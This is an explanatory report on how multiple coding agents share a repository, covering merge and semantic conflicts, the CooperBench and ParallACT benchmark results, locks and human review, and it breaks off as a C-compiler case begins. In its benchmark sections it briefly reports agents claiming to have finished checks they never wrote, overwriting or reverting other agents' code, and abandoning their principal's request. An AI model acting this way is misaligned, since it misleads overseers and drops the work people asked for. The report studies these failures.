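# Coordinating coding agents on a shared codebase while keeping human oversight

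## Agent-first development and shared repositories

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task by itself. In agent-first development, such agents write the code while people set the goals, rules and checks. Several agents can now change one software project at the same time, which brings back an old problem of human programming teams. Two contributors who do not know of each other's work can each write correct code that breaks the program when combined. Human teams deal with this through shared tools and habits, such as separate copies of the code, review by a colleague and some agreement on who does what. Agents can use the same tools, but they can produce changes faster than people can read them. The rules for sharing a project therefore now also affect how much of the work a person can follow and redirect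 in time.

### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. It gives the model tools for opening files and running programs, passes back the results, supplies standing instructions and sets limits, such as a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses, although people often use the names for the harness and model together. A harness can also run models from other developers, as Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did with both Claude Code and Codex in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*.

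How much an agent can do in one go depends heavily on its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The task, the instructions, every file the agent has opened and the output of every command share that space, and large projects do not fit in it. A compressed working copy of Anthropic's code takes up more than 25 gigabytes, according to a company passage quoted in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026). An agent therefore reads only a small part of such a project and may break a rule written in a file it never opened.

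Longer instructions are a poor remedy because they use up the same context window. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents write all of its product's code. The team first tried one big instruction file, but found that it crowded out the task and the code and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a table of contents, roughly 100 lines long, that points the agent to other documents in the project.

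A single agent is also slow because it edits, runs the tests, waits, reads the errors and edits again, all in sequence. Lopopolo mentions single runs of more than six hours on one task. Letting the agent run longer doesn't help much either. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, doubled a lone agent's step limit from 100 to 200 on long programming tasks. The results improved only marginally, and in some cases got worse.

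An alternative is to split the work among several agents, each with its own context window. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a guide for working developers, asserts that three focused agents consistently beat one generalist working three times as long. Geng and Neubig found more mixed results when they had agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuild the code behind published research papers. A manager agent with two workers scored 63.3%, against 57.2% for a single agent, but took about 2,080 seconds instead of 1,800 and cost about twice as much. This doesn't prove that teams are slow, since much newer models exist and a single agent that gets less done will naturally finish sooner, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding agents saves time.

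### How a change enters a repository

A repository stores a project's code and its full history of changes. Most programmers manage theirs with Git, a version-control program, and many keep a shared copy on GitHub, a hosting service. Suppose someone asks for a small change to an address book program so that it ignores capitalization when it sorts names.

The programmer starts from a working copy, which is the project's files on a disk, and creates a branch. A branch is a separate line of history where changes can accumulate without affecting the main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. Two agents working in the same folder would overwrite each other's unfinished work. To prevent this, Git provides worktrees, which are additional working copies of the same repository, each in its own folder and on its own branch. Worktrees keep the files separate, but the code in one folder may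 still be incompatible with the code in another.

Once the sorting function works, the programmer records the new state as a commit, a snapshot with a short message about what changed. The programmer then pushes (uploads) the branch to the shared repository and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can read and comment on before it joins the main branch. On most serious projects, a pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program with the change included and runs the automated tests. A reviewer reads the changed lines and asks for corrections or approves them. Finally, somebody merges the branch, and Git combines it with whatever other people have merged in the meantime. A merge gate is a condition that a change must meet before it can be merged; common ones are passing the tests and getting a person's approval.

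Traditionally, a person decides whether a change is worth making, how to make it, whether the result is good enough and whether to merge it. CI only runs tests that somebody chose to write, and makes none of these decisions.

Agents can now do nearly all of this work, including the review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organizations have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in making review look like a problem. Even so, teams can no longer assume that a human has read an approved pull request.

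### What separates agent-first development from older uses of AI

Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines while a developer types. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and so has at least glanced at everything that goes into the program. A developer who works with one agent follows the code somewhat less closely, but still asks for something, waits, looks at the result and corrects it. Osmani compares working with one agent to pair programming, where two people share one screen, and working with several to managing a team.

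In agent-first development, developers no longer expect to write or correct code by hand. Lopopolo's motto for it is "Humans steer. Agents execute." When an agent on the OpenAI team fails, the engineers ask which tool, rule or document it lacked and have the agent add it, instead of fixing the code themselves. Developers therefore make fewer decisions about individual lines of code and more about goals, tests and standing rules.

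Whether development is agent-first does not depend on the number of agents. One agent can build a small program in an agent-first way, and a developer who writes most code by hand can still use three agents to fix bugs. In practice, agent-first developers tend to run several agents at once, because a person who has stopped typing code has little reason to wait for one agent to finish before starting the next.

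### How common parallel agents are

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The figure comes from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which puts the September count at 110 million. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an outside tracker, reports that 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled through 27 September carried an agent's mark. Its share may be lower because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories and because a search for marks misses any agent that leaves none. Neither number directly measures agent-first development, since a person may completely rewrite an agent's draft.

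It is harder to establish how often agents share a repository. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) provides the best evidence, from 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time. Counted by pull request, the overlap is much higher, at 79.4%, because busy repositories account for most of the activity. An open pull request may wait for a reviewer long after its agent has finished, so the overlap measures unmerged changes, not agents working simultaneously. The data are also dated, since only 459 of the pull requests came from Claude Code, for which Amplifying counted about 1.6 million in one week of October 2026.

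Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of the developers surveyed use agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Of those who use several specialized agents, 85% use them daily, compared with 54% of those who use a single agent.

The heaviest use is inside AI companies. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure appears to be a record rather than a typical day. According to Willison's description of the company's chart, Anthropic merged about 17,000 changes a day in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure. Anthropic built its own version-control system to handle the volume. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) explains how GitHub has redesigned its storage so that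 thousands of agents can push to one repository at once.

Sources differ somewhat on what now holds development back. Anthropic blames version control, builds and CI designed for human scale. In the survey that Kerner reports, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck, and only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Reviewers' understanding is much harder to scale than servers, which money and engineering can speed up, and projects have so far written few rules about it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 53.5% of the repositories studied used agent context files, which hold standing instructions for agents, but only 7 of 316 had a stated policy on contributions from agents.

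### One principal or several

A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent works. It matters a great deal whether the agents in a repository share one.

In the address book example, a second request might be to let users sort names in descending order. Mediratta and colleagues use a pair of sorting requests like these to distinguish two settings. In the single-principal setting, one person wants both features and gives them to a planner, an agent that divides and assigns work. The planner receives both requests, detects that they affect the same line of code, and can have the workers write one sorting call that does both jobs. In the multi-principal setting, two people each send their own agent, and neither agent has the other's request. Each may replace the sorting call with a version that works alone but conflicts with the other agent's version.

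A central planner could easily coordinate work for two developers. Mediratta and colleagues argue that this approach fails on large projects, where the planner would have to collect requests from thousands of people before any work could start. It would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They call the multi-principal setting, in which agents act for different people, "multi-agent by necessity", and built a benchmark, ParallACT, to test agents in it.

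Nobody seems to know which setting is more common. Xu and colleagues found that in 99.5% of overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same agent product, but such pairs could come from either one person running many copies of one tool or two colleagues who both use Codex.

The settings also differ in who has the authority to settle a disagreement between agents. A single principal can settle it by choosing. When there are several principals, the agents may disagree because two people want different things, and if the agents resolve the conflict without telling them, they have made a decision that those people should have made.

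### The four parts of a coordination protocol

A coordination protocol is a set of rules for when each agent acts, what it sees, how it communicates and how changes are combined. Mediratta and colleagues call this a "coordination strategy" and divide it into the four parts below. The examples come from Osmani, who has three agents build a small bookmarks manager under a parent agent, and from Geng and Neubig, who tested a manager-and-workers system.

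| Part | What it fixes | Osmani's bookmarks manager | Geng and Neubig's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | When each agent acts, and whether agents overlap in time | The database and validation agents run together; the agent for the web interface waits for both | The manager assigns a task only after it has merged everything the task depends on |
| Observation | What each agent can see of the repository and of the others' work | Each agent sees its own files; the last one also reads the reports of the other two | Each worker has its own worktree, which starts from the main branch |
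| Communication | Whether and how agents exchange information other than through code | Written reports, with no messages between agents | Structured task descriptions from the manager; workers report back by committing |
| Combination | How separate changes become one program | The parent must give each agent different files, or two may write to the same one | Git merges each commit, and the worker whose commit conflicts must repair it |

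The parts can partly replace one another. An agent that can read another agent's branch needs fewer messages. Agents that take strict turns have less to combine at the end, but they lose the time that working in parallel was supposed to save.

This definition does not mention people. Mediratta and colleagues judge a strategy by whether the final code satisfies both requests, how much of each request it satisfies, and how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) it uses. These are sensible measures of coordination, but a protocol could do well on all of them and still leave the principals with a program they do not understand, or with decisions they learn about only after the merge. Each rule therefore has to be judged on both whether it saves time and whether it keeps people able to understand and direct the work.

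Practitioners disagree about how much to rely on human review. Lopopolo's team keeps few merge gates and makes human review optional, arguing that with so many changes "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. Osmani calls human review "the safety system" for as long as automatic checking lags behind what agents can produce. Which approach is better depends partly on whether people notice bad changes while they are still easy to correct.

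## How agents' changes conflict

People can correct a bad combination of changes early only if something draws their attention to it. Git stops at some conflicts and leaves them for a person or an agent to resolve. Other conflicts merge without warning and show up later as failed tests, or as wrong results that no test checks for.

### How two requests interact

Mediratta and colleagues distinguish three relationships between two requests to change existing code. Non-interacting requirements lead to separate changes that combine with little or no adjustment. For example, one agent updates a version number and another sets a size limit on a cache (a store of recent results kept for reuse). Complementary requirements depend on each other's code. For example, one agent writes a function and another writes the code that calls it, so the two must agree on what the function returns. Contradictory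 requirements lead both agents to rewrite the same code in ways that fail when Git or a script simply combines the two changes.

"Contradictory" is a slightly misleading name, because one program can still satisfy both requests even though the obvious edits conflict. If one person wants names sorted from A to Z by default and another wants Z to A, no program can satisfy both, and somebody has to choose. The ParallACT benchmark leaves such cases out, so it tests whether agents can find a joint solution but not whether they notice that a choice belongs to their principals.

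The same pair of requests may lead to a merge conflict, a semantic conflict, duplicated work or no problem at all, depending on the code the agents write.

### A merge conflict in one line

Suppose the address book program lists names with this Python function:

```python
def list_names(names):
    return sorted(names)
```

Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, so the names "adam", "Ben" and "Zoe" come out as Ben, Zoe, adam. One agent makes it ignore capitalization by comparing lowercase versions of the names:

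```python
def list_names(names):
    return sorted(names, key=str.lower)
```

Another agent starts from the same original and adds an option for descending order:

```python
def list_names(names, descending=False):
    return sorted(names, reverse=descending)
```

Each version does what its principal asked for. Both agents rewrote the `return` line, however, so Git cannot combine the versions and reports a merge conflict. Picking one of them doesn't help. With the version that ignores capitalization, any code that asks for descending order crashes, because the function has no such option. With the other version, "adam" is back behind "Zoe". The solution is a line that neither agent wrote:

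```python
def list_names(names, descending=False):
    return sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
```

ParallACT contains a similar real case from Ansible, a program for managing servers. Ansible has a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. One request was to make the check stricter, so that it rejects accented letters and reserved words such as `True`. The other was to add an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. Two agents worked in parallel. One replaced the function's body, and the other added the option to the old body. Each change passed its own agent's tests, but Git reported a conflict. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the task when one agent had both requests, and in all eight set-ups where two agents took turns.

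### A semantic conflict that merges cleanly

For complementary requirements, Mediratta and colleagues give the example of a lookup function that returns a list while its new caller expects a dictionary (a collection in which each entry has a name). In the address book, it could look like this:

```python
# contacts.py, written by one agent
def find(book, text):
    return [c for c in book if text in c["name"]]

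# invite.py, written by another agent
def email_of(book, name):
    matches = find(book, name)
    return matches[name]["email"]
```

The agent that wrote `email_of` had no finished `find`, so it tested against a stand-in that returned a dictionary. The two agents edited different files, so Git merges their changes without reporting a conflict. The first email lookup then fails with a Python error because the real `find` returns a list, whose items can be accessed only by position, not by name.

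A crash is at least easy to notice. In some programming languages, the compiler (which translates code into a runnable form) would refuse to build the combined program. Xu and colleagues count such cases separately as build conflicts. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that is much harder to spot. One agent caches prices to speed up lookups, and changes the update function to clear the old price from the cache. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes new prices straight to the database. When a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns the cached 100. Nothing crashes, and a reviewer who reads either change by itself will find nothing wrong.

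### Duplicated work

Agents can also duplicate each other's work. When two agents create a file with the same name but different contents, Git reports an add/add conflict. Xu and colleagues replayed merges between pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time, and 15.1% of the conflicts they found were of this type. In another 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. Most of the rest were ordinary conflicting edits within a file. The add/add figure includes only some duplicated work, because two agents can write the same function under different names without causing a merge conflict. The project then has two copies that somebody has to keep consistent.

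A ParallACT task built on Vuls, a program that scans devices for known security flaws, shows how agents can duplicate each other's work. One request was to make Vuls recognize a certain family of network switches. The other was to choose software labels according to the hardware Vuls had recognized. The agent with the second request didn't know anyone else was working on recognition, so it wrote its own. Keeping both agents' code would have listed the same hardware twice. When Mediratta and colleagues told the agents only that a peer was working on a related request, the combined result passed.

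### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in January 2026, was the first benchmark built to measure how well coding agents work together on such tasks. It contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features to add to the same starting code. The team checked that the features are compatible by writing a single solution that implements every feature in a group and running all the tests on it. However, the separately written reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks.

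Each agent received one feature and worked on its own copy of the code. It could not see its partner's files but could send messages at any time, and every message appeared in the partner's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, used a small model to repair trivial conflicts such as different indentation, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent.

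With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Removing the message tool did not significantly change the pairs' success rate, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Khatua and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing agreement on where each agent will edit from agreement on what the code should do. Agents that named files and line numbers avoided overlapping edits, and the conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one failed run, however, the agents had divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

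To find the causes of failure, the team read through 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three groups:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** An agent heard its partner's plan and then carried on as if the partner's code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** In one run, an agent promised a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it. The partner had no way of verifying the claim from its own copy.
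- **Poor messages (26%).** Agents left direct questions unanswered, for example, so that both went ahead on their own assumptions.

With only 50 runs, the shares are rough. They do suggest that better-written messages alone would have fixed a minority of the failures.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and later results on the same benchmark are quite different. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed scores from published runs with GPT-5.5. A single agent succeeded on 55.5% of all 652 tasks and two equal agents on 50.5%, so the gap had shrunk to five percentage points. A lead agent with a second agent under it did best, at 61.8%. The newer pairs could share work through Git, so the smaller gap may not be due only to better models. The gap was still wide with Claude Opus 4.6, where a single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks and two equal agents solved 13.

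Du and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. In one task, an option is named `compress` in the description but `compression` in the tests. In another, passing the tests requires an exact error message that isn't in the description. They excluded 183 of the 652 tasks for such reasons. On the remaining 469, the single agent reaches 66.3% and the equal pair 59.1%, so the original scores somewhat understate how well agents do these tasks, but the single agent still does better than the pair.

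In their own system, Relic, agents turn repeated problems into rules that the software enforces. Relic scores 79.1% on those 469 tasks, compared with 74.4% for the lead-and-member team. That lead is less certain, because Relic ran on a different model from the team and its developers carried out the audit while they were running it. Without exclusions, the two are nearly level, at 63.0% and 63.5%, on the tasks where Relic has a verdict. The 47-task comparison is fairer, since every system there used Claude Opus 4.6. Relic solved 28 tasks, the single agent 26 and the ordinary pair 13, which suggests that the loss from splitting work between equals is avoidable.

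### ParallACT

Agents in CooperBench are told that they have a partner. ParallACT also covers agents that don't know they have one. It has 155 instances from 11 open-source projects, 85 contradictory and 70 complementary. Each instance pairs a request from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of programming tasks for single agents, with a new request. Mediratta and colleagues built 27 instances by hand, had GPT 5.6 Sol generate the other 128 using those as examples, and checked all of them manually.

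An instance also had to pass a series of automatic soundness checks. For a contradictory instance:

1. The original code must fail both sides' tests.
2. Each reference solution must pass its own tests when applied alone.
3. Applying the two solutions one after the other must fail the combined tests.
4. Merging them with Git must fail the combined tests as well.
5. A specially written joint solution must pass.

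For a complementary instance, each reference solution must fail a shared integration test by itself, and the two together must pass it.

Because of these checks, a contradictory instance is included only if independent solutions are known not to combine, so agents that work in isolation are almost certain to score low. The conditions that raise the score are more informative. Complementary instances are easier because their reference solutions fit together, and agents can succeed without any contact if they happen to choose the same interface.

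The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which ran on 85 of the 155 instances (50 contradictory and 35 complementary). Cost is the number of tokens used, relative to one agent doing both jobs. Since providers charge different prices for different tokens, Mediratta and colleagues weight them roughly by price:

effective tokens = new input + cache writes + 0.1 × cache reads + 5 × output

Cache reads are cheap because they cover text that the model has already processed.

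| Condition | Contradictory: passed | Cost | Complementary: passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates to two others | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Sequential: one agent, then the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Sequential, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
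| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, synchronized | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages and both requests shown | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

"Aware" agents knew that a peer existed but could not contact it. In the messaging condition, agents could write to each other freely. Synchronized agents had the same tool and were instructed to send their plan before starting, report each significant change, and compare assumptions before finishing. In both conditions, messages went through a shared file. When synchronized agents used separate inboxes instead, they reached 32% and 77%, the best result for parallel agents that had only their own request. On contradictory instances, however, this setup cost 2.23 times as much as the single agent.

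With so few instances, many of the differences could be due to chance. Each contradictory instance accounts for two percentage points, and the apparent gain from awareness, from 16% to 26%, is not statistically significant. The large gaps are less likely to be due to chance, and they also appear with the six cheaper combinations of harness and open-weight model (a model that anyone can download and run) that Mediratta and colleagues tested on all 155 instances. On contradictory instances, these combinations averaged 60% with one agent, 60% with two in sequence and 19% with two unaware agents in parallel. Awareness brought no improvement, while messages and synchronization brought small gains, to 24% and 27%.

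Taking turns is therefore the remedy in the table that adds the fewest tokens. One hand-off raises Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory instances from 16% to 54% with almost no change in token use. The work takes longer, though, because the second agent has to wait for the first to finish. Giving each agent another turn uses far more tokens and brings no clear benefit.

### Why correct halves fail together

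Single agents and parallel agents fail for different reasons. Mediratta and colleagues read every failed run of Claude Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel conditions. Competence failures, such as putting code in the wrong function or returning the wrong kind of value, made up 92% of the single agent's failures. On contradictory instances, 58% of the parallel failures were integration failures, in which each agent's change passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Nearly all of these produced a merge conflict. On complementary instances, the changes merged cleanly in 53% of the parallel failures but then broke because the agents had chosen different names, inputs or forms of data.

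In the paper's unaware condition, one side's change passed its own tests in 68% of contradictory instances, the other side's change passed its own tests in 92%, and at least one of the two passed in 98%. Both must therefore have passed in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of instances, which is also how often the single agent solved the whole task. But when the parallel agents' changes were combined, the program worked in only 16% of instances.

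When agents could also run the benchmark's own tests while they worked, the single agent solved 98% of the contradictory instances. Its earlier mistakes were evidently fixable with feedback, and some may have come from details that the written request left open. Parallel agents with access to their own tests also got each half right 98% of the time, but they succeeded jointly in only 38% of cases. Better tests for each agent's own task can't fix conflicts that appear only when the changes are combined.

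The single agent avoids the problem because, when it starts on the second request, its code for the first is already in the file and both requests are in its context window. With parallel agents, no agent has both requests in context when the changes are merged, and the merge step uses only the text of the code.

ParallACT probably overstates how badly merging has to go. Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining the changes and counted a success if any of them worked. The most sophisticated was a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, trained to resolve merge conflicts, and no agent had a chance to repair the result. In Geng and Neubig's system, a worker whose commit conflicts has to resolve the conflict. A capable agent that knew both requests might repair many of the merges that failed in ParallACT, although someone would first have to notice the merges that raise no conflict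 but produce broken code.

### Messages that come too late

Scores for messaging were low even though communication went both ways in 94% of runs. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, and 88% of the conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the code in dispute. These messages were better than the vague and inaccurate ones that Khatua and colleagues describe, perhaps because the model is newer.

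Timing was the main problem. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. The message tool may partly explain this. ParallACT's agents had to run a command to check for new messages, and mostly did so at the beginning and end of their work, whereas CooperBench puts each message into the partner's next prompt.

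Agents' changes often conflicted even when the agents had agreed on a plan. In 59% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents settled on specific names, inputs or a division of the work, but 61% of the runs with such an agreement ended in a merge conflict. Often both agents then wrote the agreed design into the same function. Git compares text, so a different variable name or order of imports was enough to make two copies of the same design conflict.

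Deciding who would write the disputed code helped much more. When Mediratta and colleagues showed each agent the other's request, the agents named an owner in 85% of their conversations about contradictory tasks, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with a named owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of runs, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew. That is a sensible way to get working code, but the agent that withdrew dropped its principal's request, believing that a stranger's agent would take care of it.

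Xia and colleagues provide evidence that agents can use information about each other's changes if they get it in time. In their experiment, one change altered functions that another agent was about to use. Giving GPT-5.5 a short, accurate description of the completed change before it wrote its own code prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. In practice, such a description is rarely available because the other change is usually still unfinished. Interface contracts, which fix names and inputs in advance, are one way around this.

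### Why edit history led to more overwriting

In the table's sequential conditions, the second agent saw only the current state of the files. Mediratta and colleagues also ran versions in which agents could look up who had changed what. With this access, agents removed at least half of the lines their predecessor had just added in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without it. When each agent had two turns, they deleted and restored each other's code in 39% of runs, up from 15%. The researchers had expected the access to make agents more careful with each other's work.

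The agents' transcripts suggest a reason. Without the history, an agent tends to treat the code it finds as part of how the program works, and builds on it. With the history, it sees that another agent recently made an edit. It knows only its own request, so it judges the edit against that request, takes it for a failed attempt at the same job, and replaces it. The history also makes it easy to restore an earlier version. Agents used Git commands to do this in 31% of the back-and-forth cases with the history, compared with 7% without it.

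Overwriting mostly harms the person whose agent went first. In runs with an overwrite, the first agent's request worked in the end 37% of the time, compared with 73% in other runs. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference, since they could cause both more overwriting and more failures. The second agent's request worked about as often with or without an overwrite, so nothing looks wrong to the person who made it.

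The effect on overall success was smaller. Adding history to a single hand-off lowered Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on contradictory instances from 54% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the open-weight models, the average fell from 60% to 53%, which was statistically significant. The problem was probably that the second agent wasn't shown what the first had been asked to do, rather than that it had too much information.

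### Whether the results apply to large teams

Both benchmarks mostly use pairs of agents and tasks chosen to conflict. As Mediratta and colleagues acknowledge, this shows how well agents handle conflicts but not how often conflicts arise.

Xia and colleagues come closest to testing the difference. They took 417 pairs of changes that developers had merged into the web framework Django. The two changes in each pair edited at least one file in common. Agents then solved the two tasks in each pair independently. Only one of the 834 runs produced a test that passed with each change alone and failed with both. An earlier version of the grading had reported many more, but most of those tests failed with one of the changes alone. When the team instead built tasks by deliberately altering 12 of Django's functions, 97% of runs had conflicts.

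Neither figure is a realistic estimate for everyday work. The 97% comes from tasks designed to fail. The single case in 834 is too low because review had probably already made the original changes compatible, and because the selection included only pairs whose original changes merged cleanly. That requirement alone removed about 36% of the candidates in one representative batch.

Merge conflicts are easier to count in real repositories. Xu and colleagues found them in 19.8% of pairs of pull requests from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 agent-written pull requests against their target branches, and 27.67% conflicted. Their sample leaves out pull requests that people had already merged, so it overstates the rate for agents' work in general. Changes of about 2 lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, compared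 with nearly 30% for changes of about 25 lines. Smaller pull requests may therefore avoid some conflicts, although splitting a large change into several also creates more pull requests to merge.

Larger teams have many more opportunities for conflict. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. If 19.8% of pairs conflicted, 10 agents would produce about 9 merge conflicts and 100 agents about 980. The real number is likely to be lower in a big project, where most agents work in different parts of the code. It depends on how people divide the work, which a benchmark of paired agents can't measure. Testing changes in pairs can also miss problems, since three changes may fail together even though any two of them work.

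The only direct test with more than two agents is small. Khatua and colleagues ran 46 tasks with two, three and four agents, and success fell from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable because more features have to work at once. If each agent's feature had the same independent chance of working, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual results are clearly worse, which fits the idea that coordination gets harder as teams grow. But these tasks, too, were chosen to overlap, and the models were from 2025.

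Mediratta and colleagues argue that taking turns, the remedy that worked best for pairs, becomes infeasible with many agents, because each of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. This is true if every agent must wait for every other. But if most requests don't interact, only the few agents that need the same code must take turns, while the rest can work in parallel. Locks and planned schedules both rely on separating these two groups, so their success depends on how well someone can predict which requests will conflict.

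## Claims, locks and schedules

Letting agents work in parallel unless they need the same code requires a way to decide who may change which code, and when. An agent can make a claim by recording that it is taking a task or a part of the code. A lock is a claim that keeps everyone else out until the agent releases it. Some methods instead let all agents work freely and check for conflicts when they save, while others set the order of work in advance. The methods also differ in what happens when an agent misjudges which code its task will touch.

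### What a worktree can prevent

Suppose two agents share one folder and both open `contacts.py`. One speeds up a function and saves the file. The other, still working from the old text, fixes a bug elsewhere in the file and saves, which erases the speed-up. Neither agent sees an error. Database engineers call this a lost update. It can also happen between an agent and a person or a code editor. Monperrus describes a bug in the editor Antigravity, whose autosave could create an empty file while an agent was still writing it. The agent then found that the file already existed and skipped the rest of its work.

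Worktrees prevent this, because Git later merges the two versions and either keeps both edits or reports a conflict.

However, worktrees don't prevent semantic conflicts. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these to stale reads, in which an agent relies on code that has changed since the agent read it. The paper argues that agents are especially prone to such errors because a model may think for minutes between reading and writing, whereas ordinary programs take milliseconds. A worktree makes the gap longer, since the agent can't see another agent's change until the merge.

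Results on how much worktrees help are mixed. Yang and colleagues point out that Geng and Neubig's team of agents scored 55.5% without worktrees, about eight percentage points lower than with them and slightly below a single agent. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write the missing code in 16 Python projects. Four agents scored 63.8% with worktrees and 65.4% when they were only told to stay out of each other's files.

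### Exclusive locks

An exclusive lock works as follows:

1. Before editing, an agent asks for the lock on a file, a function or a task.
2. If the lock is free, the system records the agent as its holder. Checking and recording must happen in a single step, or two agents could both find the lock free.
3. The holder reads the current code, edits and tests it, and saves the result.
4. It releases the lock, and the next agent starts from the new version.

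Claude Code's experimental feature for teams of agents uses locks in this way when agents pick tasks from a shared list, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The locks cover tasks, not files, so the documentation still advises giving each agent different files.

Locks caused problems long before coding agents existed. *Version Control Basics*, a chapter of the manual for the version-control program Subversion, describes a programmer who goes on vacation without unlocking a file, and another who has to wait to edit the end of a file while a colleague edits the beginning. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with agents, which sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed and so block every task that depends on it. The Subversion manual also warns that locks can create a false sense of security, because two people can lock different files that depend on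 each other and still make incompatible changes. Locks may even make this more likely, because people who feel protected by them see less reason to talk to each other.

Smaller locks reduce needless waiting, but an agent then needs several, which can lead to deadlock. If one agent has locked `contacts.py` and needs `invite.py`, while another has locked `invite.py` and needs `contacts.py`, both wait forever unless something intervenes.

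In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each, using tasks from office work and server administration rather than programming. Under two-phase locking, a standard database method, agents locked everything they read or changed and kept the locks until they finished. They deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average, and each time the system had to undo one agent's work and restart it. The pairs were only 1.04 times as fast as two agents working one after the other. This kind of locking suits agents poorly because they read so much before they start, so they lock many things they will never change.

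### The limit of a single lock

Even without deadlocks, a lock that everyone needs puts a ceiling on the whole team. Let *T* be the time an agent needs for one task when it never waits, and *s* the fraction of that time for which it must hold the lock. Without any waiting, *n* agents would finish *n*/*T* tasks per hour. But each task occupies the lock for *sT* hours, and only one agent can hold it at a time, so at most 1/(*sT*) tasks per hour can get through. One agent working alone finishes 1/*T* tasks per hour. Dividing by this gives the most that *n* agents can do, measured in single agents' work:

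speed-up ≤ min(*n*, 1/*s*)

If each agent needs the lock for 15 minutes of every working hour, then *s* = 0.25 and 20 agents do at most the work of four. They will usually do less, because several agents may ask for the lock at once and leave it idle at other times. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, abandoned locks after a trial with many agents.

Holding the lock for less time therefore helps. If agents edit in worktrees and each needs the lock only for a one-minute merge every hour, the ceiling rises to 60 agents. If they also hold it during ten minutes of tests, the ceiling falls to between five and six. Separate locks for separate files also help, but only until many agents need the same file.

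### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave every task its own lock when he had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. He described the project in early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. No agent directed the others, and they could not message each other.

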